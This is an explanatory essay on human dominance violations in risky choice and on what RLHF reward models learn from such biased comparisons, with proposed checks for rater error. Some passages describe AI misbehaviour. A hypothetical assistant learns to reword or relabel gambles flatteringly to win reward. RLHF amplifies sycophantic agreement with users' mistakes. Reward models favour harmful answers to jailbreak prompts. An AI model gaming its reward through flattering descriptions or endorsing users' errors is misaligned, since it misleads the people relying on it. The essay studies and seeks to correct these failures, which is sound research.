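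In a laboratory experiment in which one participant in 20 played for real, people offered $38.70 for a $50 Amazon card, $30.47 to open a box containing that card, and $39.24 to open a box and take either a $50 or a $100 card without knowing which. People did not value the lottery below its worst prize, although anyone who would pay $38.70 for a $50 card should pay more than $39.24 for an even chance of doubling it. They offered more for the box with the uncertain card than for the box with the $50 card, as internality requires.

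The main weakness of this account is the empty cell in the table. Mislavsky and Simonsohn never tested a transaction that was risky but not weird, and they concede that risk might lower prices just as much in an ordinary setting. Such a test is hard to design because the riskless version used for comparison must also be ordinary. Shares are an ordinary risky purchase, for example, but a share with no risk would be weird. The experiment with six labels has the same problem. Participants rated a coin flip that pays the same certificate on heads and tails as weirder than a real gamble, so puzzlement could explain why people offered less for guaranteed certificates with risky labels.

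Mislavsky and Simonsohn also note that, in the original data, people made the same median offer, $37.50, for a 99% chance of the $100 certificate (with the $50 one otherwise) as for a 1% chance of it. They speculate that a lottery that nearly always pays its top prize may arouse suspicion, because ordinary lotteries rarely do. People's tendency to misjudge very small and very large probabilities could also explain the identical offers.

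### Choosing between cash and a gift card

The experiments on labels and unexplained features measured prices, whereas reward models usually learn from choices. Yang and colleagues leave open whether labels affect choices in the same way. Ahler and Sood's surveys are more relevant because people chose between cash and either an Amazon gift card or a lottery over two such cards. Ahler and Sood analysed responses from 674 people from the survey company Lucid and 814 from Prolific, all of whom had passed an attention check. The Prolific participants also chose how to receive a small bonus.

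| Survey | Alternative to cash | Took the cash |
|---|---|---|
| Lucid, $25 in cash | $50 card | 36.5% |
| | Lottery: $50 or $100 card | 61.5% |
| | Same lottery, with a sentence guaranteeing at least $50 | 44.7% |
| Prolific, $25 in cash | $50 card | 24% |
| | Lottery: $50 or $100 card | 40% |
| | Same lottery, with a slightly worse lottery also on offer | 34% |
| | Card whose value depends on a lottery that 50 of every 100 people win at $50 and 50 at $100 | 21% |
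| Prolific bonus, $0.25 in cash | $0.50 card | 64% |
| | Card worth $0.50 or $1, depending on a coin toss | 48% |
| | Card worth $0.50 or $1, after a question about a lottery's lowest prize | 54% |

The lottery should be at least as popular as the $50 card, but in the Lucid survey it was 25 percentage points less popular. No single choice here violates dominance, since a person who never shops at Amazon may sensibly prefer $25 in cash to any of the cards. But by the reasoning used for prices, at least a quarter of people would take the card over the cash and the cash over the lottery. A reward model fitted to both sets of choices would therefore rank the lottery below its worst prize.

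Adding the guarantee closed about two-thirds of the gap, and the remaining 8 points could be due to chance. This is the clearest evidence for misreading, because the rest of the question stayed the same.

The version with natural frequencies, which states chances as numbers of people instead of percentages, eliminated the gap. However, it also introduced the option as "an Amazon gift card" instead of "a lottery". Ahler and Sood credit the frequencies, but Yang and colleagues' results suggest that the new label could explain much of the change.

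The effect vanished in the bonus study, where people were less likely to take the cash when the alternative was uncertain. Ahler and Sood conclude that there is no effect when people have an incentive. This is too strong, because two other teams found that people set low prices for lotteries with real money at stake. The bonus was also tiny, and this study too called the uncertain option a gift card. Asking people beforehand about a lottery's lowest prize did not help, since slightly more took the cash (54% against 48%).

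Ahler and Sood also asked some people to choose directly between the $50 card and the lottery, the only question in their surveys in which one option dominates the other. They excluded the answers from their analysis because they thought the answers were too hard to interpret. A direct comparison might make the lottery's advantage clearer, but it also replaces $25 in cash with a more tempting alternative.

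### When the low price is a mistake

Many teams have found this effect with short verbal descriptions of a "lottery", but it usually shrinks or disappears when the description changes. People's preference for G− over G+ was much more robust, and persisted through ten different displays and a training exercise. The airline experiment and Sonsino's auction are the best remaining evidence that some people place a lower value on uncertain prizes even when the label is harmless or they can see their own valuations. However, the airline result comes from a single comparison of 98 people, and some bidders may have misunderstood the auction's long description.

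If a person values a gamble below its worst prize because they misread it, they are mistaken about what is on offer. Their aims are sound, and they would change their answer if the gamble were explained to them.

A real dislike of uncertainty would be a preference. Someone who hates waiting to find out what they have won gets something worse from a lottery that pays a $50 card than from buying the card outright. If the description of each outcome includes the wait, the low price no longer violates internality. But this dislike should lower the price whatever the lottery is called, and in Yang and colleagues' experiments the effect depended on the label. A moral objection to gambling would also be a preference, and could explain why buyers avoid anything called a lottery. If so, people who already owned a lottery ticket should have accepted a low price for it, but they asked as much as the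 owners of an uncertain gift certificate.

Fear of a bad deal looks more like a mistake. Someone willing to pay $40 for a $50 certificate cannot get a worse deal by paying $40 for a ticket that yields that certificate or a better one. Buyers who don't know what they will get are sensible to worry about overpaying, but that caution doesn't apply when even the worst prize is worth the price to them.

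Suspicion of unexplained features is harder to classify. Strange offers often have a catch, and a person who doubts that the box contains what the seller promises has good reason to pay less. If the offer is honest, the doubt is mistaken, but it may still have been reasonable given what the person knew. The price they are willing to pay then reflects both their trust in the seller and how much they want the card.

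## What a standard reward model learns from these choices

The training data for a reward model records a rater's choice but not the reason for it. Someone who misread the lottery, someone who failed to add up the branches and someone who hates waiting for a result all produce the same label, and training fits rewards that make such labels probable. What the model learns depends on how the developer has defined the reward. If the reward must be calculated from the outcomes and their probabilities, a dominance violation can lead the model to assign a lower reward to more money. If the reward can be any function of the text, the model can learn to assign higher rewards to some descriptions of a lottery than to others.

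### Fitting a utility function to G+ and G−

Suppose a developer assumes that raters follow expected utility theory, with an unknown utility function u, and that the Bradley-Terry model with β = 1 links utilities to choices. As before, the difference between the two gambles is

EU(G+) − EU(G−) = 0.05 · [(u(£14) − u(£12)) + (u(£96) − u(£90))]

When Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues showed people the combined form, 68% chose G−. The log-odds of choosing G+ were therefore log(0.32/0.68), or −0.75. For the model to reproduce that figure, the sum in square brackets must be about −15, so at least one of the two differences must be negative. The fitted model implies that people prefer £12 to £14, or £90 to £96, or both.

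The implied preference is also implausibly strong, because each difference has a weight of only 0.05. If the two differences are equal and sum to −15, the model predicts that 99.9% of people would take a sure £90 over a sure £96. The developer could prevent this by requiring that u never fall as money rises. The best fit would then set both differences to zero and predict an even split, although two-thirds of the raters chose the same gamble.

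In split form, only 18% chose G−, which gives log-odds of +1.52 and a sum of about +30. Both forms involve the same four utilities, so no utility function fits both sets of choices. The two groups had 343 and 385 people, and the gap between their log-odds is about 13 times its standard error, which is too large to be sampling error.

A developer who stored only the prizes and probabilities, not how they were displayed, would pool the two sets. With equal numbers from each, 57% of the choices are correct and the log-odds are +0.28. This fit looks unremarkable because the reward again rises with money, and raters seem unreliable on a pair whose average payouts differ by 40p. The average loss is 0.683, barely below the 0.693 that coin-flipping would give, so the data appear to be mostly noise. A model that also took the display format as an input could reduce the loss to 0.549, so much of the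 apparent noise is a predictable response to the display.

The pooled result also depends on the share of choices that come from each form. If more than 64% come from the combined form, the log-odds turn negative and the model again learns that more money is worse. The result also depends on who makes the choices. Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues cite earlier studies in which about 70% of high-school graduates, 60% of people with bachelor's degrees and 50% of people with PhDs violated dominance. The rate was 42% among PhDs who had read an article or book on decision making. The log-odds for the dominant gamble therefore range from −0.85 for the high-school graduates to +0.32 for the PhDs who had done this reading. Two developers who hired different people could train reward models that disagree about whether more money is better.

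### Fitting the gift-card choices

The uncertainty effect gives a similar result with more familiar options. In the first survey by Ahler and Sood, 63.5% of people turned down $25 in cash for a $50 gift card, but only 38.5% turned it down for a lottery whose worst prize was that same card. If the cash scores zero, the card scores log(0.635/0.365), or 0.55, and the lottery scores −0.47. The gap is 1.02, so the Bradley-Terry model predicts that 74% of people would take the card over the lottery.

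The same calculation for the other versions, again with cash at zero, shows how much the prediction depends on the description.

| Survey and description of the uncertain option | Score of the card | Score of the uncertain option | Predicted share choosing the card over it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lucid, lottery | 0.55 | −0.47 | 74% |
| Lucid, lottery with the guarantee spelled out | 0.55 | 0.21 | 58% |
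| Prolific, lottery | 1.15 | 0.41 | 68% |
| Prolific, card whose value depends on a lottery, in natural frequencies | 1.15 | 1.32 | 46% |
| Prolific bonus, card whose value depends on a coin toss | −0.58 | 0.08 | 34% |

The sentence guaranteeing at least $50 reduces the gap from 1.02 to 0.34. The last two descriptions reverse the ranking.

These scores treat each option as a single item. If the developer instead assumes expected utility, the lottery's score must equal the average of its two prizes' scores. The $50 card scores 0.55, so the $100 card must score −1.49 for the average to be −0.47. That is well below the score for $25 in cash, and it implies that 89% of people would prefer a $50 card to a $100 one. With the guarantee added, the figure is still 66%. The model can only account for people's reluctance to choose the lottery by lowering the score of the better prize.

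The 74% is a rough estimate. If each of the Lucid survey's four groups had about 170 people, sampling error alone would give a range of about 64% to 81%. The figure may also be too high for a direct choice between the card and the lottery, which Ahler and Sood left out of their results. The model's 74% comes from two separate comparisons with cash, and people seldom choose a dominated option when the dominance is obvious.

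### Rewarding the outcome or the description

Both fits fail because the choices violate the structure of the reward, and making u more flexible would not help. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021) describes a version in which u is a neural network and the probability of choosing a gamble is proportional to the exponential of its expected utility. The network can assign any values to the prizes, but a gamble's score is still the probability-weighted average of those values, so the combined and split forms always score the same.

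The usual reward model for language has no such structure. It scores the text of an option, so it can give two descriptions of the same lottery different scores. It can therefore fit both the 68% and the 18%, and it can score the gift-card lottery below its worst prize without implying anything about $100 cards.

Free-form models usually predict choices best. Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues ran what was then the largest experiment on risky choice for *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (2021). According to *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, an unconstrained neural network trained on all of the data outperformed every existing psychological theory. *Language Models Trained to do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice* (2024) reports that, on the same collection of choices, prospect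 theory explained 51.5% of the variance and a neural network trained directly on the choices explained 82.7%.

Free-form models also do well when the options contain no numbers. Marantz and Plonsky (2025), in *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries*, used 1,000 pairs of lotteries that a language model had described without stating the payoffs or probabilities. About 31 people chose between the options in each pair, for a bonus that depended on the real payoffs. A fine-tuned GPT-4o, given only the descriptions, predicted the majority choice in 87% of the pairs held back for testing. A method that first extracted the features of a psychological theory from the text had more than three times GPT-4o's squared error. But with numerical lotteries, a hybrid of theory and machine learning predicted choices better than the fine-tuned language model.

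One of their pairs shows the risk of using such a model as a reward. Option A pays 1 for certain. Option B pays 5 with probability 0.23 and 2 otherwise, so it dominates A. The options are also described in words: A "may seem appealing for its consistency", while B offers an advantage to risk-takers who seek the excitement of a larger gain. Both descriptions are accurate, and a cautious reader could sensibly choose A based on them. But a reward model trained on that choice learns to predict it correctly by assigning a higher value to the option that always pays less.

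### What a system trained on the description would offer

The experiments on G+ and G− contain enough comparisons to sketch a free-form reward for all four descriptions. Set G+ in combined form to zero. G− in combined form then scores 0.75. People who had a preference between the two forms of G+ favoured the split one by 214 to 55, which puts split G+ at 1.36. Split G− is 1.52 lower, at −0.16. The figures come from different samples and are only illustrative, but the ranking is:

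1. G+ in split form (1.36)
2. G− in combined form (0.75)
3. G+ in combined form (0)
4. G− in split form (−0.16)

Suppose a developer trains an assistant on this reward to recommend gambles. If the required format merges equal prizes into one line, the assistant learns to recommend G−, and its users get 40p less on average than they would from G+. If the assistant can choose its own wording, it learns to recommend G+ and list the £96 prize twice. The user then gets the better gamble, but only because it could be described in a flattering way. The reward would also favour splitting the good prizes and merging the bad ones in any other gamble, so a poor gamble described this way could outrank a better one described plainly.

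With the gift cards, the assistant would steer people from the lottery to the $50 card, which would cost them an average of $25 in card value. If the training data also included the natural-frequency version, the assistant could raise its score by calling the lottery "an Amazon gift card". This label might help users, since it leads more of them to choose the better option. But the assistant would have learned to relabel lotteries, and the reward would not restrict the relabeling to lotteries worth taking.

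Existing reward models are sensitive to wording, though not always for this reason. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, altered the items in a standard test of reward models in ways that should not affect which answer is better. In the mathematics problems, every correct solution had its final answer in a box and every incorrect one had it under a heading. Swapping the two formats reduced one leading model's accuracy from above 95% to 73%. In robotics, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, kept a recording of a robot's behaviour fixed and reworded its goal. For more than half of the recordings, some general-purpose models gave the same behaviour a failing score under one wording and a passing score under another. Two smaller models trained on robot recordings with progress scores did so for about 10% of recordings under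 the same kind of rewording.

Part of this comes from the models, not from people. A model can score the wording "pick radish, then place in pink bowl" differently from a paraphrase even if no rater preferred that wording. In other cases, the cue comes from the choices. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) describes a reward model that learned to exploit surface cues that predicted the chosen response in its training data. The number of branches is also a cue that comes from the choices, so more data of the same kind would teach it to the model more thoroughly.

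Wu and colleagues reduced reward models' sensitivity to wording by training them to give similar scores to an answer and its paraphrase. On ordinary chat questions, the accuracy lost through rewording fell from 15.3 to 7.9 percentage points, but accuracy on the original wording also fell by 3 points. A developer could train a model the same way on the combined and split forms of each gamble. But if both forms must score the same, the model would again have to fit one number to two conflicting sets of choices. With equal amounts of data it would prefer G+ by 0.28, and with mostly combined forms it would prefer G−. This training stops the assistant from gaining by rewording, but it doesn't show which description brought out the raters' values.

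### Irrationality as hidden context

The form of the display is an example of hidden context, which *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines as anything that affects raters' choices but is not an input to the reward model. The paper's other examples include the rater's identity, the instructions the rater followed, and irrationality. It writes the value that guides a choice as u(a, z), where a is the option and z is the hidden context. In this notation, a momentary misjudgment is a value of z that makes an option seem better or worse than usual.

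Standard preference learning must reduce these varying values to one score per option. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, if raters compare all pairs equally often, this method ranks options by Borda count, the average probability that raters prefer an option to another one. With only two options, this is majority vote, which is why the ranking of G+ and G− flips when the combined form supplies 64% of the choices.

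Borda count reflects how often people prefer an option and largely leaves out how much is at stake for them. In the paper's example, most users of a college application chatbot come from high-income families and slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. A minority need the grant badly, but the learned reward is still higher for leaving it out. Similarly, a widespread error that costs each rater pennies can outweigh correct judgments by a few people for whom the difference matters a great deal.

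The learned ranking matches the ranking by average utility if hidden context adds the same kind of random error to every option, independently. Errors about G+ and G− don't meet this condition, because the combined form makes one gamble look worse and the other look better. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover average utility from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data, so something other than the choices has to resolve the conflict between the two forms.

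Their own proposal, distributional preference learning, aims to detect hidden context. In place of one score, the model gives each option a range of possible scores with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. The probability of a choice is

P(A over B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A large σ suggests that the option's value depends on something the model can't see. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on a dataset in which raters judged some answers by how helpful they were and others by how harmless. The text explained 89% of the variation in scores when the model learned from the helpfulness comparisons alone, 77% for harmlessness alone and 53% for the two combined. The drop revealed the conflict between the two aims without any label saying which comparison came from which.

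The ranges also helped with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A standard reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful answer for 25% of jailbreaks. With one version of the new method, judging each answer by the bottom 1% of its range cut this to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%.

The method detects disagreement, so it can miss dominance violations when most raters agree, as they do on G−. If everyone sees the combined form, the model can fit the 68% majority for G− by giving it a higher mean, without widening either range. If the data mix both forms, the ranges may widen enough to prompt a developer to investigate, but they would not indicate which form to trust.

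### How training enlarges a consistent tilt

Training the system to score well on the reward model can amplify the reward model's error. In the ideal case, training on the objective set out earlier, which penalizes divergence from the reference system with strength τ, multiplies the odds of one response over another by exp(reward gap / τ). In combined form, G−'s reward is higher by 0.75. If the system initially recommends each gamble half the time, it will recommend G− 68% of the time after training at τ = 1, 95% at τ = 0.25 and 99.9% at τ = 0.1. A two-thirds majority among raters can thus become near-unanimity in the system's recommendations. The result also depends on the starting rate, since a system that initially recommends G− only 1% of the time reaches 17% at τ = 0.25.

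Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse this process for sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with a user's mistaken belief. They take pairs in which one answer agrees with the mistake and the other corrects it, and average the log-odds that raters choose the one that agrees. If the Bradley-Terry model can fit the raters' choices, a positive average means that agreement gets a higher average reward than correction, and a negative one means the reverse. Light training then makes the behaviour with the higher average reward more common. Under heavier training the highest-scoring answers matter most, and these can favour the other behaviour.

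Because the average is over log-odds, a few lopsided pairs can outweigh many close ones. Suppose raters choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, and 1% of the time in the tenth. The average is 0.9 · 0.41 − 0.1 · 4.60, or about −0.09, so the reward favours correction even though raters preferred agreement in most pairs. Similarly, a few glaring errors that nearly everyone rejects could offset raters' mild general preference for a dominated kind of answer.

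Shapira and colleagues then tested public reward models on factual questions to which they had added a user's mistaken belief. For each question they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. The endorsing answers scored higher on average for 30–40% of the questions. Generating more answers and keeping the highest-scoring one made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the rest. Because the experiment starts from finished reward models, it confirms the second half of the account, from reward to behaviour, but doesn't show how much of the bias toward endorsing mistakes came from raters.

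Horter and colleagues used simulated raters to measure how labels affect a trained model's behaviour. They took questions designed to trigger cognitive biases, paired the correct answer with a biased one, and controlled how often the labels favoured the biased answer. Before this training, their language model gave the correct answer 42.4% of the time. After training with a fixed β on labels that favoured the correct answer only a quarter of the time, it answered correctly 1.8% of the time. With evenly divided labels the figure was 47.9%, so imperfect labels did no harm when they favoured neither answer.

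A much smaller shift could also matter. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) considers raters whose judgment changes under stress, for example after long exposure to distressing material. If a fifth of the labels come from such raters, and stress raises their chance of preferring one kind of answer by 15 percentage points, the overall preference for that kind moves from 50% to 53%. The reward gap moves by 0.12, which at τ = 0.1 more than triples the odds of that kind of answer. Hiring more raters under the same conditions would give a more precise estimate of the shifted preference, but the shift would remain. The paper proposes a hypothesis and a way to audit for it, and the figures are illustrative. Nobody has yet measured such a shift in RLHF data. The shift towards G− is far larger, and experimenters have measured it repeatedly.

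Shapira and colleagues also derive a remedy for the training stage, which is to subtract a penalty from the reward of every answer that endorses a false belief. The penalty is just large enough to keep such answers from becoming more common than they were before training. These answers are hard to detect, because agreement is often implicit and a system under training may learn to give answers that the detector misses. Dominance between lotteries with stated prizes and probabilities is much easier to detect, because a short program can compare the chances of reaching each amount. A similar penalty could stop training from making recommendations of G− more common, but it would not make them less common than they were before training. It would also leave the reward model's other conclusions about money unchanged.

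## Designing the comparison task: planted checks and clearer questions

A developer who controls how raters see the options can find where raters go wrong and change those questions, instead of correcting for the errors during training. To do this, the developer plants pairs with a known answer, repeats them, and rewords or redraws the question.

### Planting pairs with a known answer

Even a large collection of ordinary comparisons may not expose irrational choices. Lim and Strzalecki (2026) prove in *Axioms and Anomalies with Finite Data* that if an experimenter draws the prizes at random from a continuous range, then with probability one some utility function fits every choice a person makes, whatever they choose and however many pairs they see.

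Expected utility theory can explain choices between random pairs because each pair brings in new prizes. Suppose a rater takes $41.20 for certain over an even chance of $97.35 or $3.10. The theory can explain this by assigning $97.35 a low utility. The next pair has different prizes, whose utilities haven't been set yet, so the theory can explain that choice too. It can even explain a choice of $10 over $20, because the theory itself doesn't require more money to be better.

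Peterson and colleagues' large experiment on risky choice drew its gambles at random. Lim and Strzalecki checked the answers of 4,741 participants and found that none of them had been asked questions that could reveal a violation of expected utility theory. Once they also required utility to rise with money, 2,035 participants had seen questions that could reveal a violation, and 414 of them (20%) committed one. When Lim and Strzalecki counted only the questions that a participant answered the same way all five times, 92 of 1,024 participants (9%) committed a violation, so answers that changed between repetitions probably account for many of the 414.

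A reward model with an unrestricted utility function could likewise fit randomly drawn comparisons perfectly, and the fit would be no evidence that raters follow expected utility theory. The developer has to set traps. Three kinds of planted pair are useful:

- an obvious pair, in which the gambles are identical except for one better prize
- a hidden pair in combined form, such as G+ and G−
- the same hidden pair in split form, shown well apart from the combined one

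Obvious pairs catch raters who aren't reading, but they don't identify those who will choose G−. Comparing responses to the two forms of the hidden pair shows how much the display affects the choice. All three types of pair should look like the rest of the task, or raters will learn to take special care with them.

Comparing the two forms also rules out random error as the explanation. A noisy rater makes more mistakes when two options are close in value, so a difference between two violation rates may only mean that one pair was closer. Lim and Strzalecki avoid this problem in Allais-type tests by choosing pairs with the same difference in expected utility, for which random error would produce the same split of choices. The combined and split forms of a planted pair meet this condition because they present the same gambles. About 30 raters per form would be enough to detect a gap as large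 as the one Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues found.

Planted pairs need their own share of the comparison budget. Liu and colleagues describe methods that choose which comparisons to ask, and of whom, to learn the most about the reward. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a comparison is most informative when the model predicts an even split. A predicted split of 96 to 4 makes it less than a sixth as informative, other things being equal. Such a method will therefore avoid pairs whose answer seems certain, including obvious checks.

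### Repeating pairs to separate slips from systematic violations

You can't tell from a violation rate alone whether raters prefer the dominated option or repeatedly choose it by mistake. In *TEMAP2.R*, Birnbaum and Quispe-Torreblanca (2018) describe true-and-error analysis, the method used for the earlier estimates of how many people really prefer G−. It requires each person to answer each question at least twice in one session, with other questions in between.

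Suppose 100 raters see a planted pair twice, and 40 of them choose the dominated option each time. Here are two ways this could happen:

| | Dominated option both times | Changed their answer | Dominant option both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 16 | 48 | 36 |
| Group 2 | 31 | 18 | 51 |

As before, p is the share of raters who really prefer the dominated option, e is the chance of a slip, and the share who change their answer is 2e(1 − e). In group 2 this is 0.18, which gives e = 0.10. The violation rate is p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e, and solving for p gives

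p = (violation rate − e) / (1 − 2e) = (0.40 − 0.10) / 0.80 = 0.375

In group 1, the share of raters who change their choice is 0.48, so e = 0.40 and p = 0. Nobody in this group prefers the dominated option, but the pair confuses everyone. In group 2, more than a third of raters consistently choose the dominated option. A standard reward model would learn the same thing from both groups.

This version assumes that everyone makes errors equally often. But people who prefer the dominated option may be more careless, and one pair shown twice yields too little information to estimate a separate error rate for them. Birnbaum and Quispe-Torreblanca therefore use two questions, each asked twice. A person's four answers can form 16 patterns, which is enough to estimate up to four error rates and still test whether the model fits.

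In one application of the method, 107 people faced a version of the Allais paradox. The first question offered a 20% chance of $48 or a 10% chance of $96, with $4 otherwise. The second offered an 80% chance of $96 with $48 otherwise, or a 90% chance of $96 with $4 otherwise. Under expected utility theory, a person takes the safer gamble in both questions or in neither. But 43 people chose the riskier gamble in the first question and the safer one in the second, both times they were asked. If everyone followed expected utility theory and deviated only by mistake, even the most generous version of the model would predict 21 such people. The estimated share of people whose true preferences violated the theory in this way was 65% with one error rate per question and 46% with two.

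The same data also cast doubt on the common assumption that each answer is an independent draw with the same probabilities for everyone. If that were true, about 42 people would have given the same pair of answers both times, but 67 did. People differ in stable ways, and fitting a single β for all raters treats these differences as noise.

A rater who remembers their first answer to a repeated question may give it again, which makes slips look rarer than they are. A rater who misreads a lottery the same way both times is counted as truly preferring the dominated option. Repetition therefore identifies systematic violations but not their causes. Such violations probably matter in ordinary RLHF data too, since Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that raters' inconsistency was skewed in particular directions in two datasets.

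### Violation rates in different tasks

The type of task also affects how often people choose dominated options. Williams (2023), in *Violations of first-order stochastic dominance*, compared several tasks that economists use to measure risk attitudes, using data from 140 students who did most or all of them.

In some tasks, students divided a budget between two securities that pay out in different states of the world. Suppose the states are equally likely, the securities cost $0.40 and $0.60 per unit, and the budget is $12. A student who buys 7.5 units of the cheaper security and 15 of the more expensive one has made a dominated choice, because swapping the quantities would give the same chances of the same payouts for $10.50, leaving $1.50 to spend. In other tasks, students faced a list of six choices between a safer and a riskier gamble, where switching back and forth implies a dominated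 choice.

| Task | Dominated choices | If students chose at random |
|---|---|---|
| List of six choices, in text | 8% | 90% |
| List of six choices, as dots on a graph (two versions) | 11%, 19% | 90% |
| Picking a point on a budget line | 13% | 39% |
| Sliders, with the option to keep some cash | 10% | 39% |
| Sliders, with all cash spent | 11% | 39% |

The last column shows why the raw rates are hard to compare. The text list and the sliders have similar rates, but the list gives careless people many more chances to violate dominance.

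Most violations in the budget tasks were tiny. Some students clicked a few dozen pixels from an undominated choice, and only about 1% of choices were what Williams calls major violations. A pairwise label can't record how large a violation is, because a near miss and a gross error both appear as a choice of the worse option. Violations were also widespread. Only 14% of students made none, and the most any student made was 16 in 38 opportunities.

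These rates are far below the 60–70% for hidden pairs, but none of the tasks varied how the branches were listed. So the low rates are weak evidence that a budget line or a slider would protect raters from that error.

### Flagging dominated choices between written answers

For written answers, the developer can plant some pairs in which one answer is known to be better, such as a correct and an incorrect solution to a problem. To check choices on the remaining pairs, reviewers can score each answer on several qualities while other people choose between the answers as usual. The developer then flags any case where the chosen answer is dominated by the other on those scores.

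*TrustJudge* (2025) defines a simpler version of this check for language models that act as judges. It counts a conflict whenever the judge's overall scores for two answers disagree with its direct comparison, including when the scores tie but the judge picks a winner. The conflict ratio is the share of pairs in conflict. A flag is easier to interpret when the judge scores several qualities instead of giving one overall score, because readers can see on which qualities the chosen answer scored lower.

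Noisy scores will cause some choices to be wrongly flagged as dominance violations. If two answers are equally good but a reviewer by chance gives one an extra point for clarity, that answer appears to dominate, and people who choose between them at random will seem to violate dominance about half the time. Requiring a gap of two points, or agreement between two reviewers, would remove many of these cases. Having the same person score and choose would remove disagreements between people, but that person may adjust the scores to justify the choice.

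A flag can also be wrong because the reviewers never scored the quality that decided the choice. *JudgeProfile* (2026) studied language-model judges using an inventory of 87 attributes and found that judges that agreed about the measured attributes could still pick different winners. The best response to a flagged choice is to ask the rater what the chosen answer did better.

### Language models as raters

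Many developers now use language models in place of some human raters, so the same checks should apply to the models. The nearest test so far is in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026), which asked twelve models to choose between portfolios described by average return and standard deviation. When one portfolio had a higher average return and a lower standard deviation, every model chose it.

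This kind of dominance was obvious and somewhat different from the kind at issue here. Lottery A dominates a sure $100 although its payout varies more, so a test based on average and spread would exclude that pair. The models also had to answer with a single token, without reasoning first. They failed in subtler ways, too, as most strongly favoured one position when the two portfolios were identical, and adding a dominated third portfolio changed the relative odds of choosing each of the original two.

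No published study appears to have given language-model raters hidden pairs like G+ and G−, or compared their valuations of a gamble and its worst prize. The indirect evidence is mixed. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik tested 20 models on risky choices in *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) and found that reasoning models were close to rational and insensitive to the order and framing of the options, while conversational models were sensitive to both. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) also found that models came closer to the axioms of rational choice when they think before answering. But Avena, Bet and Busoni report in *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) that eight models averaged 96% on standard probability exercises and only 59% on counterintuitive ones, and that disguising familiar problems cut performance by more than 20%.

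A model that works through the probabilities should detect hidden dominance much more easily than people do, since the calculation takes only a few lines. A judge that answers at once is more likely to respond to the number of branches. A developer can easily run the test in both forms and both orders. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) already checks judges by reversing every pair and measuring how often the verdict fails to reverse with it.

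Repeating questions matters for models too. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) found that, even when the prompt and option order are fixed, models' inconsistent choices form patterns that random error around a single ranking can't explain. Averaging more answers from the same model would not remove these patterns.

### Changing what raters see

If the planted pairs reveal systematic violations, the next step is to change the question, for example by simply showing both options together. Christopher Hsee (1998) found that people who saw only one set of dinnerware valued a small intact set more than a larger set that contained the same pieces plus some extra intact ones and some broken ones. People who saw both sets valued the larger one more. John List (2002) found the same reversal in bids for sports cards. Adding a few inferior cards to a good set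 lowered its value only when people judged the sets separately.

Most RLHF tasks show two answers side by side, but a developer who collects separate scores and converts them into comparisons loses the protection this provides. The choice seems to matter less when language models are the judges. *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026) found no significant difference overall between separate scoring and direct comparison, partly because many models gave every reply the same score, which turned all their pairs into ties.

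Seeing both options does not help when the dominance is hidden, since people violated dominance with G+ and G− even though the two always appeared together. For lotteries, it works better to list matching branches, and a program can do this for any pair. It orders each lottery's prizes from best to worst, records the running total of probability at the end of each branch, and cuts both lotteries at all of those points. G+ has cuts at 0.90 and 0.95, and G− at 0.85 and 0.90. Cutting both at 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95 gives the four-branch split form. If one lottery dominates, its prize is at least as high in every row.

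When raters may misread the offer, the description should state the guaranteed minimum, as in Ahler and Sood's survey. Both options should also have the same kind of label, so that raters don't compare a "lottery" with a "gift card".

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tested more forceful changes in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. Their participants learned a game in which a vehicle loses a point for each move, gains one for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its goal. The participants then compared pairs of short routes. The researchers tried to steer them towards judging a route either by the points it earns (partial return) or by how far its moves fall short of the best possible play (regret).

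| Change | People per group | Moved choices towards partial return | Moved choices towards regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the relevant score beside each route | 39–43 | Yes | Yes |
| Teaching people to calculate it | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Teaching it in one game and testing in another | 10 | Yes | No |
| Rewording the question | 9 | Slightly | Not reliably |

Showing participants the score had a clear effect even though nobody told them to use it. In most applications, developers can't do this because they don't know the reward in advance. Teaching people to judge by regret is more practical, but regret is hard to calculate, and the people who had learned it in one game reported more trouble concentrating and applying the rule in the next.

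The new wordings had weaker and less predictable effects. "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved choices towards partial return, while "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no reliable effect on how closely choices followed regret. In a version of the game with random events, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to steer people towards a third rule, based on how a route changed their expected score, but the only significant shift was towards regret.

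None of these experiments involved dominated lotteries, but they suggest that developers should test a new question before relying on it. Birnbaum's results also support testing, because some displays that should have made dominance clearer led to more violations than plain text. Planted pairs let a developer catch such a failure before collecting thousands of labels.

### Letting raters revise their answers

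Another approach is to show raters their own inconsistencies and let them decide what to do. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, tried this with 596 Cornell students, who made hypothetical choices about investing for retirement. The survey presented the same investments in seven ways. For example, students chose between two plans drawn as a sequence of gambles, and later between the same plans with the probabilities multiplied out. The second time, 26% chose differently.

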